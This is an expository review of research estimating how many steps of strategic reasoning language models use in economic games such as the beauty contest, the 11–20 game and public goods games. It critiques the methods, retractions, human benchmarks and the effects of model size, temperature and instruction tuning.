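Little evidence remains that small models match or exceed large ones in depth of reasoning, though the study does not establish the opposite either. Its best evidence on size comes from the distilled models, which were all trained the same way. In the 50% Bayesian game, τ was 0.88, 0.65, 1.98 and 4.23 for distilled Qwen models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. In the 90% version, it rose with each increase in size, from 0.88 to 4.23. The distilled Llama with 70 billion parameters also had a higher τ than the one with 8 billion in both versions. If these fits are sound, larger models picked the dominant action more reliably. However, the appendix gives no γ for the distilled models, and τ does not rise consistently with size in the sequential game or the baseline stag hunt.

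### One precision parameter instead of two

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, used ordinary quantal response equilibrium and estimated only the precision λ, which avoided the trade-off between depth and precision. They argued that longer games played in ordinary language would be harder to solve from memory than single matrices.

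Seven models from 2024 and 2025 played 1,855 games in all 28 possible pairings, including each model against itself. There were four main games:

- In Strategic Claim, each player sees a private number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least that high and decides which claims to challenge. The higher claim wins points, and so does catching a bluff.
- In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the players exchange messages before every round.
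- In Say the Same Thing, two players start from different words and try to arrive at the same one.
- In Text-Dixit, one player gives a clue to a scene and predicts how confident the other will be in their guess.

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported closed-form equilibria for all four games but estimated λ in only the first two. In Strategic Claim, the rate of bluffing on low numbers settled at 0.353, close to the predicted 0.340. Estimates of λ in that game ranged from 0.05 to 0.61, below a human benchmark of 2.0 that the researchers took from the literature. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, λ was near zero for every model except Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which had an estimate of 1.10. The researchers suggested that cooperation over many rounds may need explicit step-by-step reasoning.

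Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew most of these findings after checking the raw replies. They had limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, and Kimi K2 often used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The software recorded an empty reply as a defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma and as a claim of 1 in Strategic Claim. Empty replies made up 78% of Kimi's moves in the first game and 99.5% in the second. Its apparent strategic skill came from the software recording defections by default against cooperative opponents. GPT-5-mini had the same problem in 86% of its Strategic Claim moves.

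The match with equilibrium also disappeared. The payoffs in the paper differed from those in the program. In the exact solution for the game the models played, players with a 1 or 2 always bluff and players with a 3 never do, so the bluffing rate on low numbers is two-thirds. One can check part of this by hand. A challenger wins 4 if the claim is a bluff and loses 2 if it is honest, so challenging breaks even when a third of claims are bluffs, which is exactly the share of bluffs among claims from 3 to 6 at equilibrium. Among valid replies, the models bluffed on low numbers 52% of the time in the last two rounds, about what random choice would give.

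The corrected estimates for Strategic Claim are higher than the originals, and two are gone.

| Model | λ, first version | λ, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 1.11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.06 | not estimable |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.05 | not estimable |

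The comparison with people is also gone. It compared λ values from games with different payoffs, although λ changes with the units of payment. The ranking does not support any conclusion about model size, because most of the companies do not publish parameter counts and the two models that dropped out are both reasoning models.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the corrected λ is 0.00 for all six remaining models, with upper limits of 0.002 or less, although these models cooperated in roughly 90–95% of rounds with valid replies. The method treats each round as a separate one-shot game, in which defection always yields the higher payoff, so the fit can only represent such frequent cooperation as indifference to payoffs. The γ = 0 fits in the 22-model study have the same problem, and dropping τ did not fix it. Steady cooperation may well be sensible in a repeated game, but a model of one-shot payoffs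 cannot account for it.

The first version also reported that Claude Haiku stopped bluffing entirely when a formal description of the game replaced the story, a claim since retracted. The analysis had counted missing data as no bluffs. After recalculation, Haiku's bluffing rate did not change with the wording, while GPT-4o-mini's rose eightfold. Each condition had only ten games.

Even the five remaining estimates need careful interpretation. Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested quantal response on choices not used in the fit. Where the replies were genuine, a simple fixed tendency for each model predicted those choices better than quantal response did.

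## Guessing games with human results for comparison

In most of the matrix games above, players at every depth of reasoning make the same choice, so fitting their choices cannot distinguish the depths. Guessing games avoid this problem because each further step of reasoning leads to a different number. Economists have also run them on thousands of people, whose results give researchers a benchmark for models. Kader and Lee made the most careful comparison so far, with six models and three games. They conclude that reasoning models think one or two steps further than standard models and "often match or exceed human performance". The gap between the two kinds of model is large in two of the three games. The claim about human performance is weaker because Kader and Lee treat numbers closer to the equilibrium as better play, even though such numbers often lose against real people.

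### Six models and their instructions

Kader and Lee tested a standard model and a reasoning model from each of three companies: GPT-4 and o1-preview from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 (with its thinking mode on) from Anthropic, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from Google. The newest of these is from May 2025. Each model gave 100 independent answers in every one-shot version of the beauty contest and the 11–20 game.

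The prompts told the model to act as a human decision maker and that the other players were human too. The only format requirement was to put the final answer in square brackets, so a standard model could reason in writing first. This is an advantage over the 22-model study, where models had to answer without any visible thinking.

The comprehension questions covered best responses as well as rules. In one, ten opponents have chosen 0, 80, 43, 70, 21, 33, 37, 18, 50 and 50, and any number from 22 to 31 wins. All six models answered such questions correctly for the beauty contest. They could do the arithmetic once they had the other players' numbers, so a bad guess in the real game suggests a bad forecast of what those players would choose.

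### The beauty contest

The baseline had eleven players and a target of two-thirds of the average. Five other versions each changed one feature. The table gives the estimated τ, the average number of reasoning steps in a cognitive hierarchy.

| | Baseline | Target ½ | Target 4/3 | Two players | Group size not given | Median instead of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
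| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.17 | 1.26 | 2.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| o1-preview | 4.42 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 7.09 | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 4.00 | 2.83 | 0.00 | 2.33 | 2.15 | 2.45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 2.12 | 0.00 | 1.86 | 2.22 | 2.46 |
| People | 0.00 | 1.08 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 3.01 | 2.46 |

In the baseline, the reasoning models average 3.6 steps of reasoning and the standard models 2.0. Within each company, the reasoning model is ahead by 1.1 to 2.0 steps. The two groups overlap, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Some estimates are also imprecise. For example, the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 4 in the baseline runs from 0 to 4.23.

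The standard models' depth of reasoning was sensitive to small changes in the game. GPT-4's depth fell from 2.39 steps to 0.56 when the target changed from two-thirds to one-half, although both versions require the same reasoning with a different multiplier.

Almost all signs of reasoning in the models disappeared when the target was four-thirds. The equilibrium is then 100, and each step of reasoning raises the guess, from 50 to 66.7 and then 88.9. Kader and Lee suspect that the models learned the game from texts in which the numbers nearly always go down. That may be right, but people also do badly in this version, with a τ of 0.36, and Camerer and colleagues' estimates for similar games were even lower. The models' failure is therefore weak evidence of memorisation.

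The row for people is the least reliable part of the table. A τ of 0 in the baseline would mean that Nagel's 67 students all picked numbers at random, yet nearly half of them guessed close to a level-1 or level-2 number. Even the upper end of the interval, 1.09, is below the usual values for people. The human estimates range from 0 to 3.01 across the six versions, and they come from different groups, including Nagel's students, people who entered newspaper contests and the subjects of a study designed for children. GPT-4 is more than two steps ahead of people in one column and more than two steps behind in another, and much of that change comes from variation in the human estimates.

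The two-player version gives the clearest result, because the lower number always wins and 0 is a dominant strategy. o1 chose 0 almost every time. The other models did not, although they had all correctly answered that any number below 20 beats an opponent's 20, and both worked examples in the prompt showed the lower number winning. People find this version hard too. In an experiment by Brit Grosskopf and Rosemarie Nagel, 10% of students and 37% of audience members at academic conferences on decision-making chose 0.

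*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in five models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each model gave 50 answers to each of 16 versions of the game, which were modelled on earlier experiments. None of the five models, which did not include o1, identified the dominant strategy with two players.

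### Two-person guessing games

In 2006, Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford published a less familiar game that makes the levels of reasoning easier to separate. Each of two players has a range of permitted numbers and a personal multiplier, and tries to guess the opponent's number times that multiplier. A perfect guess earns 300 points, and a guess that misses by d, up to 200, earns 300 − 1.1d.

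Suppose player 1 can choose a number from 100 to 900 and has a multiplier of 0.5, while player 2 can choose from 100 to 500 and has a multiplier of 1.5. A level-0 player guesses at random, so the average guess is 500 for player 1 and 300 for player 2. The best responses are then as follows.

| Level | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 300 |
| 1 | 150 | 500 (750, cut to the limit) |
| 2 | 250 | 225 |
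| 3 | 112.5 | 375 |
| 4 | 187.5 | 168.75 |
| Equilibrium | 100 | 150 |

Across steps of reasoning, the guesses rise and fall instead of moving steadily towards 0, so a low number picked on a hunch is rarely mistaken for deep reasoning. The guesses also reach the equilibrium in a finite number of steps. Because fewer papers discuss this game, the answers are less likely to be in a model's training data.

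Kader and Lee used the original 16 rounds, which had different ranges and multipliers and no feedback. They left out GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which got nearly every best-response question wrong, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the only standard model compared with the reasoning models. The table gives τ for this game and for two versions of the 11–20 game.

| | Guessing game | 11–20 game | 11–20, flat cost |
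|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | left out | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | left out | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| o1-preview | 2.84 | 1.21 | 1.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 1.94 | 0.00 | 1.64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.51 | 1.00 | 1.89 |
| People | 1.78 | 3.14 | 2.45 |

o1 comes out one step ahead of the 88 human subjects, and the other two reasoning models are about level with them. All the intervals are wide: o1's runs from 1.78 to 4.08 and the human one from 0.81 to 3.00. A simple count supports the ranking. o1 chose the equilibrium number more often than people did in 12 of the 16 rounds, Claude Sonnet 4 in 10, Gemini 2.0 in 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 3.

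### The 11–20 game

In the 11–20 game, people did better than nearly all the models. Most of Arad and Rubinstein's students requested 17 or 18. According to the level-k fits, only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking often reasoned that far. The other models mostly requested 19 or 20 or chose without any visible pattern, as o1 and Claude Sonnet 4, among others, often did. All six models had passed the comprehension questions.

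The τ values for this game need careful interpretation because the formula behind them does not give best responses. It has each player request one less than the rounded average of the lower steps' requests. But the bonus goes only to a player who undercuts the opponent by exactly one, so the best request depends on how many opponents make each request. At the human estimate of τ = 3.14, a player at step 3 expects 11% of opponents to request 20, 35% to request 19 and 54% to request 18. The average is 18.6, which rounds to 19, so the formula assigns a request of 18. That request would earn about 24.9 on average, whereas 17 would earn about 27.9.

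The formula therefore counts a request of 17 as four steps of reasoning at this τ, although three are enough. Since 17 was the students' most common request, the human τ of 3.14 is probably too high. The level-k fits don't have this problem, and they also place people above five of the six models. The best request against Arad and Rubinstein's students was 17, so the models would have earned less money by stopping at 19 or 20.

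In the third column, every request other than 20 pays a flat 17 plus any bonus, so players lose no more of the sure payment by going below 19. Kader and Lee found deeper reasoning here in o1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers still looked random and its τ stayed at 0. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking reasoned less deeply than in the original game and mostly requested 19. Its τ still rose, which Kader and Lee attribute to its answers now clustering around a single peak, a pattern that a cognitive hierarchy fits better. The three models that improved may have reasoned less deeply in the original game partly because lower requests reduced their sure payment. That cannot be the whole explanation, because they still reasoned less deeply than people.

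### Ten rounds with feedback

Kader and Lee also ran the beauty contest for ten rounds, in groups of eleven copies of the same model. After each round, they told each copy the average, the target and whether it had won. With a target of two-thirds of the average, five models ended close to 0, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stopped at around 15. The reasoning models approached 0 sooner, and o1 started lowest. With a target of four-thirds, the same five models reached 100, faster than human groups had in earlier experiments.

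This is real learning from feedback, but it can come from just one step of reasoning per round. As in Nagel's classroom, falling numbers need not mean deeper reasoning. If every player starts at 33.3 and then names two-thirds of the previous average each time, the group reaches 0.9 by the tenth round. When the target is four-thirds of the average, the same approach takes a group from 50 to 100 in three rounds, which is why convergence is quicker there.

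Some older models learned in the same way. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (Lu, 2025) analysed games that Guo and colleagues ran in 2024 with nine early models, each playing against the other eight. In the repeated version, Claude 1, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were guessing near 0 after six rounds. Llama 2 kept guessing at random and often failed to finish.

In the one-shot version, over 150 sessions, these models reasoned at level 0 or 1. The upper limit on guesses changed between sessions, so Lu rescaled every guess to a range of 0 to 100.

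| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Claude 1 | PaLM | Baichuan 2 | ChatGLM3 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 38.9 | 41.1 | 41.6 | 47.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 52.0 | 59.5 |
| Median | 33.3 | 44.4 | 33.3 | 49.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.7 | 62.7 |

The ninth model, ChatGLM2, gave no usable answers. Lu concludes that the models reasoned less deeply than people, whose averages in published experiments range from 36.7 for Nagel's students down to 17.2 for game theorists. That is right about depth of reasoning, but unfair to GPT-3.5 as a measure of how well it played. The eight averages in the table have a mean of 47.7, so the winning number was usually near 32. GPT-3.5's typical guess of 33.3 was almost ideal, and it earned the most.

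Standard models from 2024 reasoned at a similar depth in a different kind of game. In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen-Max play each other in 15 matrix games, 11 of them randomly generated. A cognitive hierarchy model fitted to their choices gave average reasoning levels from 0.44 for Qwen-Max to 1.25 for GPT-4o. When the prompt included the results of earlier rounds, every model's level rose, to between 1.07 and 1.32. When a model first discussed the game with a second copy of itself as adviser, the level fell for five of the six, and GPT-4o mini dropped from 0.61 to 0.05. The study had no human players, so these figures don't show how the models compare with people.

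### Would a low guess beat real people?

Liu and colleagues argue that researchers should score depth of reasoning and ignore payoffs, because payoffs depend on the game. In their example, one player chooses at random and earns 3 on average, while the other works out the best response and earns only 0.5. Comparing the two players' earnings is therefore a poor test of reasoning. But the second player still earned the most that player could, and researchers can check for this in any game by comparing a choice's payoff with what the alternatives would have earned against the same opponents.

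A guess in the beauty contest is easy to check because the best guess is two-thirds of the group's average. The table checks guesses of 18 and 0 against the averages of five human groups. Lu quotes the averages for Nagel's students, the newspaper readers and the theorists. Alekseenko and colleagues quote the other two, which come from Grosskopf and Nagel's 18-person groups.

| Human group | Average guess | Winning number | 18 misses by | 0 misses by | Rival guesses that beat 18 |
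|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel's students | 36.7 | 24.5 | 6.5 | 24.5 | 19 to 30 |
| Students, groups of 18 | 29 | 19.3 | 1.3 | 19.3 | 19 to 20 |
| Newspaper readers | 23.1 | 15.4 | 2.6 | 15.4 | 13 to 17 |
| Conference audiences | 19 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 12.7 | 8 to 17 |
| Game theorists | 17.2 | 11.4 | 6.6 | 11.4 | 5 to 17 |

A guess of 18 is good against most people, because it is closer to the winning number than the group's average is in every group except the theorists. It would still often lose in Nagel's classroom, where anyone near the level-2 number of 22.2 would beat it. A guess of 0 is bad against every group, because it misses the winning number by two-thirds of the group's average, twice as far as guessing the average itself.

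The same arithmetic changes the ranking of Kader and Lee's models. In a cognitive hierarchy with GPT-4's τ of 2.39, players at two and three steps guess about 25.5 and 21.6, on either side of the 24.5 that would have won against Nagel's students. With o1's τ of 4.42, players at three, four and five steps guess about 19, 16 and 14. If the fits describe the guesses well, GPT-4 played better than o1 against the students whom Kader and Lee use as the benchmark, because o1's extra steps made its guesses too low.

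Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against human play in *BehaviorBench*. They used 1,000 cases from MobLab, a platform that runs economic games for classes, and asked each model for a number that would have won against the recorded players. The model saw the averages of any earlier rounds. In a separate task, the models made a first-round guess, and the researchers measured how far, on average, a model's guesses would have to move for their distribution to match the human one.

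| | Distance from human first guesses | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 25.1 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19.1 | 16% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.0 | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 18.0 | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.6 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 35.5 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.7 | 10% |
| HY3 | 34.2 | 10% |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.9 | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.5 | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.3 | 6% |

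Whether 17% is a good win rate depends on group size, which varied. An average player wins about 17% of games in a group of six and 9% in a group of eleven, and Huang and colleagues report no win rate for people. But all the models were tested on the same records, so they can be compared with each other. GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, won twice as often as the reasoning model GPT-5.4.

The likely reason, judging by the distances, is that GPT-5.4 and both GPT-5.6 models opened at or near the equilibrium of 0. A model that always guesses 0 is as far from people as their average guess is from 0. If people averaged in the mid-thirties, as Nagel's students did, that would be close to the measured distances of 34 to 36. A constant guess in the middle of the human range would be much closer to people's guesses. The distances don't match the win rates perfectly because the contest included later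 rounds, in which people's numbers fall and a low guess does better.

Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on data from psychology experiments, guessed much like a person, with a distance of only 15.7, but it also won only 4% of its games. To win, a player has to predict the average human guess and then guess a third below it.

### Information about the opponents

A good player would guess high against beginners and low against game theorists. Alekseenko and colleagues gave the models descriptions of the same kinds of opponents that people had faced in the original experiments, and report that the guesses shifted in the expected direction as the conditions changed. But the models' guesses were closer to the equilibrium than those of the human subjects. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models expect more sophisticated opponents than people do, which would mean that the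 models follow the logic of the game but misjudge the other players.

Lu gave models much more definite information, telling them in the prompt that some players would always choose 0. Groups of ten played five rounds. With nine such players in the group, 0 is the best choice, but GPT-3.5 lowered its number to 0 only gradually, while PaLM, the weaker model, sometimes jumped to 0 in the second round. In groups with five fixed players, the five copies of GPT-3.5 all chose the same positive number in each round and never won, because if five players choose x and five choose 0, the target is x/3, which is closer to 0 than to x. Both models date from 2023, and newer ones may use such information better.

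Liu and colleagues found that each model's level stayed about the same whichever model it played against, and take this as a sign that their measure is robust. But their baseline prompt contained only the rules and the payoffs, so a model could not know which opponent it had or adjust to it. Kader and Lee described the opponents as human in every condition, so their experiment does not show whether models adjust to different opponents either.

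People adjust their guesses to their opponents too. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that people chose lower numbers, and chose 0 more often, when they knew their opponents were language models. Nagel's students were guessing what other students would do, so their average is the right comparison for a model that expects to play against people, but not for one that expects to play against copies of itself.

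### Training for reasoning, or size?

Kader and Lee attribute the gap between their two groups to training for reasoning, and the comprehension checks partly support this. In the beauty contest, both groups could find the best response to a given list of numbers, but only the reasoning models, whose training rewards working through a problem in steps, reliably went on to work out what the other players might choose.

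But the models in each pair differ in more than that training. Claude Sonnet 4 came out seven months after the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the study, and o1-preview more than a year after GPT-4. The newer models had different training data and may also differ in size, which none of the three companies publishes, so these results cannot separate the effect of size from that of training.

Huang and colleagues included five open models of known size, and their win rates mostly rise with the number of parameters: 9% for Qwen3-4B (4 billion), 6% for Llama 3.3 (70 billion), 10% for HY3 (295 billion), 14% for DeepSeek V3.2 (671 billion) and 16% for GLM-5.2 (753 billion). But five developers made these models at different times, and the newest is also the largest. Comparing models built on the same base, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3, would be a cleaner test of training. A cleaner test of thinking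 time, which Kader and Lee did not run, would give Claude Sonnet 4 the same prompts with its thinking mode on and off.

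## Varying model size within one family

Comparing models from different developers cannot isolate the effect of size, because developers also differ in their training data, their training methods and how their models handle a prompt. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter model performs about as well as Meta's Llama 3 405B, which is more than five times as large. Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* and found that the developer explained more of the variation in cooperation in games than size did. Even models of the same size from one developer can behave very differently. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) found that Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of rounds of a repeated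 Prisoner's Dilemma and Qwen2.5-7B in all of them.

Comparing models of different sizes from one generation of one family removes most of these differences, since the developer uses roughly the same data and methods throughout, but some remain. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) states that the smallest model was trained on 12 trillion tokens and the larger ones on about 7 trillion. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a separate method for the small models, which learned from the output of stronger ones. The 22-model study also allows a comparison between the 405B and 8B Llama models, but most of their τ estimates are arbitrary.

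### Six sizes, 360 combinations

The most detailed ladder so far is by Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. It uses six Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and varies four other settings along with size:

- temperature, at five values from 0.2 to 1.3
- quantisation, which saves memory by storing each parameter with fewer bits (here four or eight)
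- base or instruction-tuned model (a base model only continues text, and instruction tuning trains it to follow requests)
- neutral, cooperative or competitive wording

These settings give 360 combinations. The models played a one-shot beauty contest with a target of two-thirds of the average, and a ten-round public goods game in groups of four. In the second game, each player received 20 tokens per round, and every token in the common fund returned 0.4 to each member. Teo ran 24 groups per combination to match the 96 people who had played the game in St. Gallen, and compared whole distributions of contributions, not just averages.

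The table gives the regression coefficients for the public goods game. Each coefficient is the change in an outcome when a setting rises by one standard deviation, and an asterisk marks those that differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. The settling level is the average contribution in rounds 6 to 10, and the decline is expressed as a proportion of the opening contribution.

| | Spread in round 1 | Opening level | Settling level | Proportional decline |
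|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (logarithm) | +0.025* | −0.010 | −0.031* | +0.054* |
| Temperature | +0.032* | +0.020* | −0.013* | +0.208* |
| Eight-bit instead of four-bit | +0.005 | −0.004 | −0.005 | −0.003 |
| Base instead of instruction-tuned | −0.001 | −0.120* | −0.080* | −0.211* |
| Cooperative wording | +0.009 | +0.012 | +0.001 | +0.023 |
| Competitive wording | +0.011 | +0.013 | +0.013 | −0.012 |

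Size had no significant effect on the opening contribution (−0.010, standard error 0.007). Temperature had a larger effect than size on every outcome except the settling level, and instruction tuning had a larger effect than size on every outcome except the spread.

The fit statistics imply that the two contribution levels are shares of the 20-token endowment, so the coefficients can be read in tokens. On that reading, an instruction-tuned model initially contributed about 4.8 tokens more than its base version and settled at a level about 3.2 tokens higher. Increasing model size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters lowered the initial contribution by 0.6 tokens, which could be chance, and the settling level by 1.9 tokens.

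Part of the instruction-tuning effect may come from the prompt. Base models can't follow requests, so Teo gave them a text that broke off just before the contribution. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well 120 pairs of base and tuned models predicted 10,050 human decisions in repeated games. Base models predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons when each version had its usual prompt format. When both versions had the same format, to control for the prompt, base models still did better about five times as often as they did worse. Tuned models predicted better in 57 of 71 comparisons on one-shot matrix games, and also in the first round of the repeated bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games. The base models' lead in repeated games was widest among the largest pairs, so making a tuned model larger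 does not necessarily bring it closer to human behaviour.

Competitive wording had no effect on average, but it raised the opening contributions of small models and lowered those of large ones. Teo's explanation, that only the larger models understood the wording, seems likely. The competitive prompt told players to maximise their own earnings, so giving more in response is hard to explain except as a misreading.

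### Does size fix the level of reasoning?

Teo concludes that each model size has its own level in the level-k hierarchy, with larger models at deeper levels. The main evidence is from the beauty contest. At temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, the average guess fell with each increase in size, except for the 3B and 32B models, which did not fit the pattern. Teo gives a p-value of 0.042 for the trend. This is 1/24, the probability that four sizes would fall in one particular order by chance, so the test covers only the four sizes that fit.

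That figure would be fair if Teo had chosen the four sizes in advance. But if six guesses are in random order, there is a 29% chance that dropping some choice of two will leave the other four in perfect descending order. There is a stated reason for excluding the 3B model, whose average guess was about 0.9 with four-bit quantisation, 44.5 with eight-bit and 39.2 at 16-bit precision, but none for excluding the 32B model. At temperatures of 0.2 and 1.3, even the guesses from the four selected sizes were out of order.

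The 32B model guessed 44.44 at every temperature, with almost no variation. This is 100 × (2/3)², the upper limit on the target once everyone has ruled out guesses above 66.7. Counted from 50, it is less than one step of reasoning, so the largest model in the series was one of the shallowest players. The winning number among Nagel's students was about 24.5, so a guess of 44.44 would have missed by about 20, and a level-1 guess of 33.3 by about 9.

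The 3B result also changes how to read the null result for quantisation, which was that four-bit and eight-bit models contributed the same amounts on average in the public goods game. In the beauty contest, the 3B model guessed near the equilibrium at four bits but showed less than one step of reasoning at eight bits, with only the quantisation changed. An experimenter who tested only the four-bit version might have taken it for the deepest reasoner of the six. Small models are especially sensitive to quantisation. In *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* (2025), the 0.6B model scored about 52% on a standard knowledge test at eight bits, and between 36% and 47% at four bits with three common methods.

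Teo's second measure of depth is how strongly a model's contribution follows the others'. Teo told the model in the prompt what the other three players would give, from 0 to 20 tokens, and fitted a line to its replies. A slope of 1 means the model gives one more token for each one-token rise in the others' average contribution.

| Temperature | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
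| 1.5B | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 7B | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 32B | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

The slope rises with size at every temperature, and the 32B model is in or close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. The gap between 1.5B and 7B is within the margin of error, but the gap between 1.5B and 32B is not. This is Teo's best evidence that size matters, but it may not be evidence about depth of reasoning. Giving nothing is the dominant strategy within a round, so the best response has a slope of zero. A steep slope shows that the model reciprocates or that the number in the prompt influenced its answer, and neither requires reasoning a step further about the other players.

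### Ten rounds, the horizon and the last round

Human contributions in the St. Gallen groups fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose slightly at every size. In the table, the final contributions are for instruction-tuned models with neutral wording, and the other rows pool all settings. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap.

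| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final contribution (tokens) | 9.8 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 15.6 | 12.5 | 8.0 |
| Change per round (tokens) | +0.24 | +0.13 | +0.19 | +0.13 | +0.16 | +0.15 |
| Distance from people | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

The smallest model matched human behaviour about as closely as the largest. Final contributions were highest for the 7B model, but the regression doesn't show this peak because it uses a single coefficient for size.

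Teo infers from the flat contributions that the models do not update their beliefs about the group as the game goes on. But contributions could also stay flat because each group consisted of four copies of one model with the same settings. Suppose each player gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the average the others gave in the previous round. Four such players settle at 10 tokens each, although all of them react to the others in every round. If one of the four always gives nothing, the other three drop to about 6.7. Groups of identical models may lack the free riders found in human groups, so flat contributions do not show that a model ignores what the others give. Adding a scripted free rider to each group would test whether the models respond to the others' contributions.

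The horizon test compared a ten-round game with one that had an 80% chance of continuing after each round. The instruction-tuned 32B model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens in the open-ended game, while smaller models and all base models contributed the same in both. The 32B model's response makes sense because full contribution can be an equilibrium when the chance of another round is at least 50% and players can punish a defector in later rounds. The open-ended game lasts five rounds on average, so greater length does not explain the higher contributions.

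For the last-round test, Teo added a sentence to the prompt saying that this was the final round. A player who had cooperated only to keep the others cooperating would now stop, and people do give less in the final round. The 32B model gave its usual amount at four of the five temperatures. Teo concludes that models retrieve a level of play that suits the type of game, "finite" or "open-ended", rather than working backwards from the end. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit a model that gives because it values the group's total, since that reason for giving still applies in the last round. The published prompt is also confusing, because it describes a ten-round task but lists the results of two rounds and then announces the final one.

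Teo also ran a version in which players could pay to fine one another. This option raises final contributions by about 12 tokens in human groups, but it lowered them by 0.3 to 2.3 tokens in models of every size. The 1.5B, 7B and 14B models tended to fine the players who had given most, while the 32B model fined those who had given least. Calling the fine a "punishment", "fee" or "deduction" had no consistent effect. The software counted unreadable replies as no fine, so the amounts are less reliable than the direction.

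### Why temperature cannot replace different players

Human guesses in the beauty contest vary because people stop reasoning at different steps, while a model's vary because its words are sampled randomly. A model's guesses can therefore be as spread out as human guesses without reflecting the same differences in depth of reasoning.

Suppose half of a group of people guesses 33.3 and the other half 22.2. The average is 27.8 and the standard deviation 5.6. An experimenter could adjust a model's temperature until its guesses formed a bell curve with the same average and standard deviation. Only about one guess in six would be within a point of either human number, and the model's most common guess would be one that nobody in the group had made. The mismatch gets worse if the target changes to half the average, because the two human types move to 25 and 12.5, and noise around 27.8 doesn't predict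 either move.

Each size of model that Teo tested concentrated its guesses on one or two numbers in the beauty contest. Higher temperatures widened the peak but did not add the other peaks seen in human guesses. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes the same contrast in other economic games, where human choices have several peaks and a model's choices usually have one.

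Temperature has a larger effect in some tasks than in others. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that a higher temperature brought a model's distribution closer to the human one in an operations management experiment. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found very little effect in repeated choices between two options, and Kader and Lee found little effect in the beauty contest.

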